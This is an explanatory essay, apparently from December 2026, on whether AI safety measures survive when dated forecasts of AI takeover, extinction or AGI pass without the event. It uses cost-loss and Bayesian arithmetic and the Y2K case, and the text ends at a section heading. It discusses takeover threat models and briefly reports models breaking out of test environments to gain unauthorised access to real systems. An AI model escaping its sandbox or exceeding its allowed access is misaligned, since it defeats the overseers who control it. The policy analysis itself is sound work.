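# Will AI safety measures survive if the risk forecasts behind them fail to arrive on schedule?

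## AI safety measures and the dated forecasts behind them

AI safety measures are the laws, company policies and technical practices that governments and developers use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some restrict the training of new models. Others require tests before release, protect models from theft, or make companies report accidents. People who argue for these measures often cite a *dated forecast*, a prediction that an event will happen, or has a stated chance of happening, by a named date. A measure's *motivating forecast* is the dated forecast that serves as the reason for adopting it.

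Suppose a parliament passes a pause on AI development in 2027 because prominent researchers warned that AI systems might seize control by the end of 2029. If people are still in charge in 2030, the pause will still be law, its costs will continue, and its opponents will be able to point out that no takeover happened. The parliament might keep the pause for other reasons, repeal it, or leave it in place and stop enforcing it. Anyone drafting such rules now would want to know which outcome is likely and whether it depends on how supporters first argued for the measure. A costly restriction justified only by an emergency should probably end if the emergency turns out not to have been real.

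In December 2026 this is a practical problem, because several of the best-known forecasts fall due within one to three years. Accusations of false alarm have already begun. In October, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) dismissed that autumn's extinction warnings as "criti-hype", a way of advertising a technology by exaggerating its dangers. Jones is also critical of the industry. The piece first appeared on the website of Pull The Plug, a campaign against the harms of AI, and argues that talk of extinction hides everyday harms.

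Slow AI progress does not explain any of this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, but they were not far off, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six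 and 18. At least for capabilities, the recent record contradicts the assumption that current forecasts will fail because AI forecasts usually predict progress too soon.

### The warnings and their wording

On 9 November, Paul Christiano began the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto organised by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The journalist Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano said his most important sentence was that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In a takeover, he said, AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US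 military.

Christiano found it hard to say how high a "high" risk is, but put it at "something like a coin flip" over the three years if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will intervene and make the true figure lower. He also saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months", though he said much of the risk lies further out. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people, is closer than he had ever believed.

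A week later, in an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano described the danger of takeover as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and as significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three, on the current course and without a slowdown. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. His estimates in the interview are consistent with the lecture, because a 50% risk spread evenly over three years comes to about 21% a year, which is significantly more than 10%. If the risk leans towards the later years, the figure for the first year would be somewhat lower.

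Jacob Coxon's warning reached far more people but contained less of a forecast. Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September with a series of posts on X. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), they reached more than 100 million people overnight. The most widely shared line, quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), was that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon was reporting what other people think is possible, and he attached no probability to it. The figure often linked to him came from Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, who replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, or by 2036, at more than 10%.

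These distinctions are quickly lost when people repeat the warning. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026), a physicist writing for editors of scientific work, pointed out that Coxon's "could" marks a possible outcome, and that dropping it turns a conditional worry into a date on which the world ends. A policy based on the shortened version rests on a much more fragile forecast than the one Coxon supplied. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) accepted Coxon as a good witness to opinion inside the companies. He rejected the opinion itself because nobody who holds it has explained in convincing detail how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting power to annihilating the whole species.

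Two co-founders of DeepMind have made dated forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and neither forecast mentions catastrophe. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years; earlier in the year his range was three to five. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance, provisionally 65%, of arriving before 2028, according to a November 2026 report on the news site Digg.

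### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

Hassabis and Legg predict what AI will be able to do, while Christiano's forecast of takeover and Coxon's of extinction concern what AI will do to people. Forecasts of the second kind need more steps. As Davila Montenegro set them out, a forecast of extinction by 2030 must predict not only that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, but also that someone will have deployed them, that they will have defeated the safeguards, and that humanity will be gone. Each transition needs its own argument. Guessing a probability for each step and multiplying them is not enough, because the uncertainties may be linked. For example, a world careless enough to deploy a dangerous system early probably also has weak safeguards.

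Christiano forecasts capability and harm separately. At full speed, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and the chance of takeover at significantly above 10%, so superintelligence could arrive within the year without a takeover. Hassabis has also made both kinds of forecast. Kanchwala noted that, in the same month as his AGI estimate, Hassabis reportedly warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless companies and governments raise their standards.

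Even "timelines", the usual word for these forecasts, covers at least six different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a long commentary on the November forecasts, listed the time until

- some AI system has a particular capability,
- AI has some given impact on the physical world,
- human decisions can no longer change the outcome,
- AI has taken over AI research, with people out of the loop,
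- AI is visibly in charge,
- everyone is dead.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly forecasts capabilities such as a superhuman AI researcher. A reader who takes "2027" to refer to the last item on the list will judge the group by an event it did not date.

The table below lists the forecasts by due date. It also includes a January 2025 projection that Kanchwala attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

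| Forecaster | Event | Kind | Stated probability | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | Capability | None | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | Capability | About 1/3 without a slowdown | November 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Harm | Nearer 10% than 1%; significantly above 10% at full speed | November 2027 |
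| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Capability | Over 50%, provisionally 65% | End of 2027 |
| Hassabis | AGI | Capability | None | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Harm | "High"; about 50% at full speed | November 2029 |
| Coxon, on others' beliefs | Human extinction | Harm | None ("could") | End of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Harm | Over 10% | September 2036 |

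A *missed date* occurs when a forecast's date passes without the predicted event. If the forecast is about capabilities, people may disagree about whether the date was missed. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test. Even a test does not necessarily settle the question. The model in question, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. In 2028 people will be able to argue either that Hassabis's forecast was right or that it was wrong. There could be no such dispute about extinction.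 Takeover falls somewhere between, since, as Mowshowitz observed, people would probably not lose the ability to change course all at once.

### How far a measure depends on a date

A pause depends on a date more than almost any other measure. After Coxon's posts Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reported. Christiano's proposal is narrower, and one can see in it exactly where the date enters. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep them from being stolen, which he thinks would take months and possibly six to 12. Otherwise, he argues, a company that later slowed down for safety's sake could watch an adversary steal its methods and race ahead. The argument works if superintelligence may be a year away. If it is 15 years away, the companies can repair their security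 while the research goes on, and the case for stopping now mostly disappears. (Christiano admitted to Patel's audience that few people share his view as it is, Constantin reported.)

Other rules have a *capability trigger*, meaning they take effect when an AI system shows a stated ability, whatever the date. Some laws use computing power as a stand-in for ability because it is easier to measure. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). If progress had stopped in 2024, such a rule would have imposed very little burden, and faster progress brings more models under it sooner. The threshold still depends partly on a forecast, because choosing 10²⁵ involved a guess about how much computing a dangerous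 model would need.

Other measures, such as security, incident reporting and outside audits, are useful at any time. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. A company has reason to keep such people out whether or not a disaster happens by 2029. Incident reporting also addresses problems that have already occurred. In the summer of 2026, both companies announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Davila Montenegro argued that independent evaluation need not wait for certainty about extinction, and that people should test whether such measures work instead of assuming it.

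The sorting applies to the arguments as well as the measures. Better security is worth having in any year, but Christiano's case for it depends on a forecast about the next 12 months. A legislature that adopted a security law on that case alone would tie a measure that needs no date to one of the most exposed forecasts in the table. Few proposals meet the standard Mowshowitz set. He wrote that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails, with no fallback, when the crucial events take longer.

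### Hits, false alarms, missed events and correct silence

Weather services have long issued warnings, and they score them by recording whether someone gave a warning and whether the event occurred. The same method works for any kind of warning.

| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Missed event | Correct silence |

A *false alarm* is a warning that no event followed in the warned place and time. A *missed event* is a harmful event that came without a warning, which is not at all the same thing as a missed date. The *false alarm ratio* (FAR) is the share of warnings that turned out to be false alarms:

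FAR = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

A service that issues 20 warnings, of which four come true, has a FAR of 16/20, or 80%. Missed events and correct silences do not enter into it. A service can therefore bring its FAR down very easily, by warning only when it is nearly certain, and the price will show up as missed events. (The false alarm *rate*, a different quantity with an unhelpfully similar name, divides false alarms by all the occasions on which no event happened, so the long stretches of correct silence make it look much smaller.)

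AI warnings are hard to fit into the table. Christiano gave a probability, so someone has to decide how high a probability must be to count as a warning. A single warning can only produce a FAR of zero or 100%, so the ratio is informative only over many warnings, and nobody has many comparable warnings of an AI takeover. Timing errors can also count twice. Suppose a warning covered the years to 2029, nobody renewed it, and a takeover happened in 2031. The scorekeeper would have to record a false alarm for the first period and a missed event for the second, even though the forecaster was right about the danger and two years early.

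### When a precaution is worth its cost

A high FAR looks like incompetence. Whether it is depends on what the precautions cost and what they prevent, and the standard way to work this out is the *cost-loss rule*. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss that it would prevent, and p the probability of the event. Someone who does nothing expects to lose p × L on average. Someone who takes the precaution pays C and, in the simplest case, loses nothing more. The precaution is the better choice when C is smaller than p × L, that is, when

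p > C/L

A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 1/20, or 5%.

If an official receives 100 warnings of this kind, each with a true probability of 10%, acting on all of them costs 100. Ignoring them all costs about 200, because around ten of the events happen and each destroys 20. The sensible policy is therefore to act every time, even though about 90 of the warnings will be false alarms. An official who acted only when an event was more likely than not would ignore them all and have no false alarms to explain, but would leave the public about 100 worse off. Hits should outnumber false alarms only when the probability exceeds 50%, and when the potential loss is large compared with the cost of acting, most warnings that justify action will have probabilities well below that.

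The simple version assumes that the precaution works perfectly. If it prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(e × L). In the example above, the threshold for a measure that prevents a quarter of the loss is a probability of 20% instead of 5%. The testing Davila Montenegro demands therefore affects which forecasts are high enough to act on. Warnings can also have costs. Marcus contends that a decade of talk about doom has mainly brought investors' money to the companies building the technology. If he is right, those costs should be included in C.

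The figure of 20 is only an illustration, and there is no agreed number for human extinction. If L is large enough, C/L falls almost to zero and the rule justifies any precaution with the slightest chance of working, including precautions that contradict one another. The formula then no longer helps, and people go back to arguing about how likely the event is and whether the measure would prevent it.

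For more ordinary losses, the date attached to a forecast can decide whether the rule supports a precaution. Many precautions, including a pause, cost something every year, so the relevant p is the probability for that year. A precaution that costs 1 a year against a loss of 20 is justified if the yearly risk is above 5%. Christiano's figure of around 10% for the coming year is comfortably above that threshold. Hubinger's figure, taken as exactly 10% and spread evenly over the decade, comes to about 1% a year, which is well below it. The two men are describing different events, and Hubinger may well expect the danger to be concentrated in certain years, so they need not disagree. But someone who moved from the first estimate to the second would have to drop the precaution. A measure that costs 0.1 a year, as a modest reporting requirement might, needs a yearly risk of only 0.5%, so either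 estimate would justify it.

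## What a missed date does and does not show

When a forecast's date passes without the predicted event, the probability used in the cost-loss rule should fall. How far it should fall depends on how much more likely that outcome was if the forecaster was wrong than if the forecaster was right. People can easily skip this comparison and treat any missed date as a refutation.

### Updating after an empty period

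Imagine an official who cannot decide between two hypotheses about a dangerous event and gives each a 50% chance. Under "short", the event has a 60% chance of happening in each three-year period. Under "long", it has a 10% chance. The official's probability for the first period is the average of the two:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

This official takes the warning seriously but should still expect the first three years to pass without the predicted event, at odds of almost two to one.

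Suppose they are. An empty period had a 40% chance under "short" and a 90% chance under "long". Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs, is to multiply the old probability of each hypothesis by the chance of what actually happened under that hypothesis, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to one:

short: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

long: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

new probability of "short": 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.45) ≈ 0.31

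The chance of the event in the next three years is now 0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 25%. After another three years without the event, the same calculation gives about 18%. The last two columns of the table show the cost-loss rule's results for a cheap safeguard with a threshold of 5% and an expensive one with a threshold of 30%, counting costs over three years.

| Empty periods so far | Probability of "short" | Chance of the event in the next period | Cheap safeguard (5%) | Expensive safeguard (30%) |
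|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | Worth having | Worth having |
| 1 | 31% | 25% | Worth having | Not worth having |
| 2 | 16% | 18% | Worth having | Not worth having |

After six years without the event, a critic would be right to say that the "short" camp has lost credibility, since the probability of "short" has fallen by two thirds. But the chance of the event has only halved, because even under "long" the risk is 10% per period. That risk is enough to justify keeping the cheap safeguard no matter how many years pass without the event. The official was right to adopt the expensive safeguard and would be right to drop it three years later.

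That last result assumes that the event will happen eventually. If the official had started with 40% on "short", 40% on "long" and 20% on "never", the chance would have been 28% at the start, already too low for the expensive safeguard, and 12% after two empty periods. It would have dropped below 5% only after seven empty periods, or 21 years.

The example simplifies in other ways too. It holds the danger constant within each hypothesis, but AI systems keep getting more capable, so the risk could rise over time. The official learns only that the event has not happened, while people who follow AI can also watch test results, the speed of research and the record of accidents. Nobody in the example does anything to prevent the event.

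By the same arithmetic, years without a catastrophe would test some current forecasts much more severely than others. Christiano gives an even chance of takeover within three years if developers go at full speed. Someone who trusts that figure exactly as much as a sceptic's 5% should lower their trust in it from 50% to about 34% if developers do go at full speed and no takeover has happened by November 2029. Hubinger's 10% forecast of extinction is much harder to test. Against a sceptic who says 1%, ten years of survival would lower trust in his figure only from 50% to 48%. His forecast could also never be recorded as a success, because nobody would survive extinction to record it.

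### Mode, median and scenario year

This arithmetic needs to start from what the forecaster predicted, and many people have got that wrong for the best-known dated forecast in the field. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and are superintelligent by December. In one ending, the leading company slows down for a few months and humanity survives. In the other, it races on, and AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that 2027 is when the people in the story lose their last chance to change course.

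The year in the title is a *scenario year*, the year in which the writers of a story set an event. It need not be the *mode*, the single most likely year, or the *median*, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the chances for 2026 and 2027 add up to only 28%, so the forecaster thinks there is a 72% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. Technology forecasts often have this lopsided shape because an invention can arrive only a few years earlier than expected but many decades later.

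*AI 2027* kept its original timeline even though its lead author's median forecast for AGI moved later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the story began in early 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story by a year or two would have been a great deal of work, and that 2027 was still at or near the most likely year for everyone on the team. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

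By then many readers had taken 2027 as a deadline. When the group published a new model with later dates at the end of 2025, TechCentral.ie ran the headline *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo was rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old mode with its new median. This mistake makes the revision look larger than it was. The gap between 2027 and Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 is nearly four years, but his own median had moved by about two and a half. Some newspapers had also credited him with results that came from Lifland's assumptions.

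The group was partly to blame. Lifland conceded that the name had contributed more than he had expected to readers' focus on the date, though he thought many of them had moved in the right direction by taking an early arrival seriously. It is also a lot to ask of newspaper readers to take "2027" in a title to mean "somewhat less likely than not by the end of 2027".

When a forecast has several steps, adding the medians for each step does not generally give the median for the whole. In the interview, Lifland's medians for full automation of coding and for AGI were about three years apart, yet his median for the time between the two events was only about 15 months. These figures can be consistent. Suppose a project has two stages, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but both stages take one year only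 36% of the time, so the median for the whole project is 11 years. A critic who adds up the medians for the stages of an AI forecast will get a date that is too early and wrongly count the forecast as missed when that date passes.

### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its dates, and the revisions show that a forecast may slip for reasons that have little to do with events. The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its estimates for AGI were as follows.

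| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The delay reported in headlines came mainly from the AI Futures Project rebuilding and correcting its model. With Lifland's central assumptions, one version of the old model put full automation of coding in January 2027, while the new *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put it in December 2031. About two of the five added years came from a smaller estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up further research, including the correction of a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another year, as did counting the computing power that experiments use. Changes to other estimates supplied the rest, and slower-than-expected AI progress accounted for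 only about 0.6 of a year.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast each quantity had moved with its path in the story. Overall, progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they had predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. Revenue had grown slightly faster than in the story, with OpenAI earning about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. At 65% speed, the 21 months between the story's publication and the start of 2027 become about 32, so the events of the story's 2027 would begin around December 2027 and run to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they had raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

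By April the group was already shortening its forecasts, this time mainly because of events. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. The forecasters had thought that this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and now estimated a doubling time of four to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the bar he thought AI would have to clear, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward again, to November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030,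 but that single date leaves out a wide range, since he gave a 10% chance of June 2027 or earlier and a 10% chance of later than October 2070.

The largest revision came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much.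 They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

This revision warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now accept. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish with confidence what had gone wrong with the model. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Unless developers act to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if they had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

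A government that repealed a safeguard in January because "the deadline had slipped" would have seen the estimates start moving earlier again within three months. Over a longer period, Kokotajlo's dates have been rather stable, with all his medians since late 2020 falling between 2027 and the end of 2030, though the earliest was for the point of no return rather than for AGI. His date has been getting closer, so the old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away does not fit him.

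In October, Todd found that many forecasters had expected AI to progress too slowly. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it even more than AI experts did. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks, at METR's stricter 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Todd attributed his own errors partly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last. He counted *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because events had moved at 70–90% of its pace. *AI 2027* still underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

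*AI 2027* may miss its date and still prove a better guide than most of the alternatives. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cited, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. If AGI arrives in 2030, *AI 2027* will have been three years early and the median academic forecast at least 17 years late. A government that had followed *AI 2027* would have had its safeguards ready too soon, which is usually less harmful than having them ready too late.

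However, Todd's results mostly concern capabilities and revenue, so they are much weaker evidence about forecasts of harm. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

### When people act on the warning

The November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows development by much. If the companies do slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecasters can fairly reply that their condition was not met. Critics will suspect an excuse, but they can check by comparing the length of the slowdown with the size of the miss, since a two-month pause cannot explain a three-year error.

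A missed date is much less informative when someone has acted to prevent the event. If the official in the earlier example had adopted a safeguard that stops nine out of ten events, the chance of the event in three years would have been 6% under "short" and 1% under "long". An empty period would have been very likely either way, so the official's belief in "short" should fall only from 50% to 49%. If the official then removed the safeguard, the chance of the event in the next period would be about 34%, which still meets the 30% threshold, compared with 25% after an empty period in which nobody had acted.

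All of this assumes that the safeguard works. Someone who believes it did nothing should use the original calculation and arrive at 25%, and three quiet years will not settle which view is right. This is the *preparedness paradox*, in which successful prevention makes the danger look as if it had never been real. The opposite error is just as easy to make, since anyone who sold a useless precaution can take credit for the same quiet years.

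### The year 2000 problem

The standard case is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look the same as 1900, and engineers feared failures in systems from payrolls to power stations. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs run from $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that nobody at a conference of Y2K managers later that month had seen more disruption than they expected. Of the failures that occurred, 80% were insignificant and 4% caused significant interruptions of service.

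People drew opposite conclusions from the smooth New Year. USINFO (2000) reported that the director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body under United Nations auspices, said the work of millions of people had "averted that crisis". Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the spending had been unproductive or at least misdirected.
Under either view, we would expect the New Year to go smoothly.

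Some of the arguments for the Y2K spending were weak. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported a congressional subcommittee chairman's argument that company boards would never have let hundreds of millions of dollars go to waste. But the boards had heard the same warnings as everyone else and had lawsuits to worry about. In another account of the period, Umpleby mentions the manager of a large British Y2K project who privately expected small effects but did not tell his superiors, because he needed their support for the repairs. He considered the work necessary and let others exaggerate the danger.

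Countries and firms that had prepared less offer better evidence, because the two explanations lead to different predictions for them. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, the unprepared should have suffered one. Quiggin recalled in *Y2K* that the dominant view in 1999 was that large organisations in the English-speaking world were ready and that results elsewhere would be dire. Governments warned travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, and experts expected small businesses to fail in large numbers. None of these predictions came true, which counts against the stronger warnings.

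How much weight the experience of the unprepared deserves depends on whether they were really unprepared and had as much to lose. Italy did not appoint a Y2K coordinator until late 1998, and he spent months without an office, staff or budget. When he began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and key businesses for some time, and apparently nobody had told the government. Countries that started late also had an easier job. The early starters had searched through huge amounts of equipment to find the few vulnerable parts and published what they learned, so the latecomers could go straight to those parts. Small firms got similar help. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software patches went out worldwide and protected people who had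 done nothing themselves.

Russia was a poor comparison for a different reason. Pozdniakov and Umpleby, in *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments*, found that the outcome there was the same as in the United States, but because Russian organisations had few computerised systems to fail. Monitoring systems at Russian and Ukrainian nuclear reactors did need repair, and American and European organisations helped local engineers fix the essential equipment. Operators ran the fossil-fuel power stations by hand.

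Reporting was uneven too. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because many people were too embarrassed to talk about it (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

A fair comparison needs two groups that ran similar equipment, differed in how much they repaired, did not benefit from each other's repairs, and reported failures equally well. Small firms within one country meet these conditions better than Italy or Russia does, though the patches undermine that comparison too. The lightly prepared groups show that a good deal of further spending achieved very little once others had found and fixed the critical faults, but they cannot show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything. On this evidence, Umpleby is probably right that some repairs were essential, and Quiggin is probably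 right that most of the money was spent on other things. A proper inquiry might have separated the essential repairs from the other spending, but the Senate committee avoided the question in its final report, as Slate noted, and Quiggin's article is one of the few serious attempts to answer it.

Even if the spending was excessive, people were not necessarily foolish to authorise it. An expert from the electric power industry told the January conference that his colleagues had been fairly confident, but not certain, that the grid would work. Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost a firm less than 1% of its operating revenue. If a firm could have lost a full year's revenue without them, the repairs were worth making as long as the probability of that loss was above about 1%.

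Some AI safeguards can be tested by comparing companies that use them with companies that don't. If companies with weak security have their models stolen and similar companies with strong security do not, that is good evidence that the security works, provided that both groups report their losses. Safeguards against accidents and criminal misuse can be tested in the same way. Safeguards against an AI takeover cannot, because a takeover that began at one careless company would affect the careful ones too. As long as no takeover has happened, careful and careless companies will have the same record.

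## How false alarms lower trust: the arithmetic and the laboratory evidence

Under the cost-loss rule, an official can be right to act on 100 warnings in a row even though most of them will be false alarms. This assumes that the official will respond to the hundredth warning as readily as to the first, but many people would not after 90 or so false alarms. The *cry-wolf effect* is a fall in trust or protective action caused by earlier false alarms. If this effect is large, giving a warning every time the rule supports one may do more harm than waiting for stronger evidence.

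### Adding distrust to the cost-loss rule

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, began with the villagers in Aesop's fable. Each time the boy shouts, six villagers lose an hour's work worth $10 each, and a wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each. The cost is $60 and the loss $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. The villagers stopped coming at around 67%. If the boy had been reporting an honest estimate of the risk, they gave up too early. (In the fable he was lying, which is a much better reason to ignore him.)

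The model adds one quantity to the cost-loss rule, the compliance rate q, which is the probability that people act on a warning. After a warning the expected cost is

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

because those who comply pay for the precaution and everyone else runs the risk. If q never changes, the best policy is still to warn whenever p exceeds C/L. An audience that always ignores a third of warnings is therefore no reason to issue fewer of them. The answer changes only if warning at lower probabilities makes people less willing to comply.

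To represent this, Roulston and Smith made compliance depend on the warning threshold t, the lowest probability at which the forecaster issues a warning:

q = t^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how badly people tolerate false alarms. At λ = 0 they always comply, and at higher values compliance falls faster as the threshold comes down. The formula gives these compliance rates:

| Warning threshold | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
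|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 40% | 1% | One in a million |
| 30% | 100% | 79% | 30% | 3% |
| 60% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 22% |

Suppose λ is 1, forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the precaution costs almost nothing compared with the loss. The best threshold in this model is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would put it near zero. The UK Met Office was then using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high by the ordinary rule. Roulston and Smith suggested that public distrust might justify the higher threshold.

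A strict warning threshold helps most when people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms and high-probability forecasts are common. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and λ at 0.2, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% doubles compliance and cuts the expected cost by more than half. When events are rare and people are very intolerant, the gain is below 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters of rare events can hardly ever give. AI catastrophe is much closer to this second case. The highest harm forecast described earlier is Christiano's even chance of takeover within three years at full speed, so a forecaster with a 60% threshold would have issued no warning based on any of these forecasts.

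Roulston and Smith chose their formula as an illustration and wrote that the true relationship is "poorly understood". In the table, compliance at a 1% threshold ranges from full to almost none, depending on the relationship assumed. They advised forecasters to publish the probability and let users set their own thresholds. A forecaster who only tells people to act has to guess their costs, losses and tolerance for false alarms.

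### A sensitive warner and a strict one

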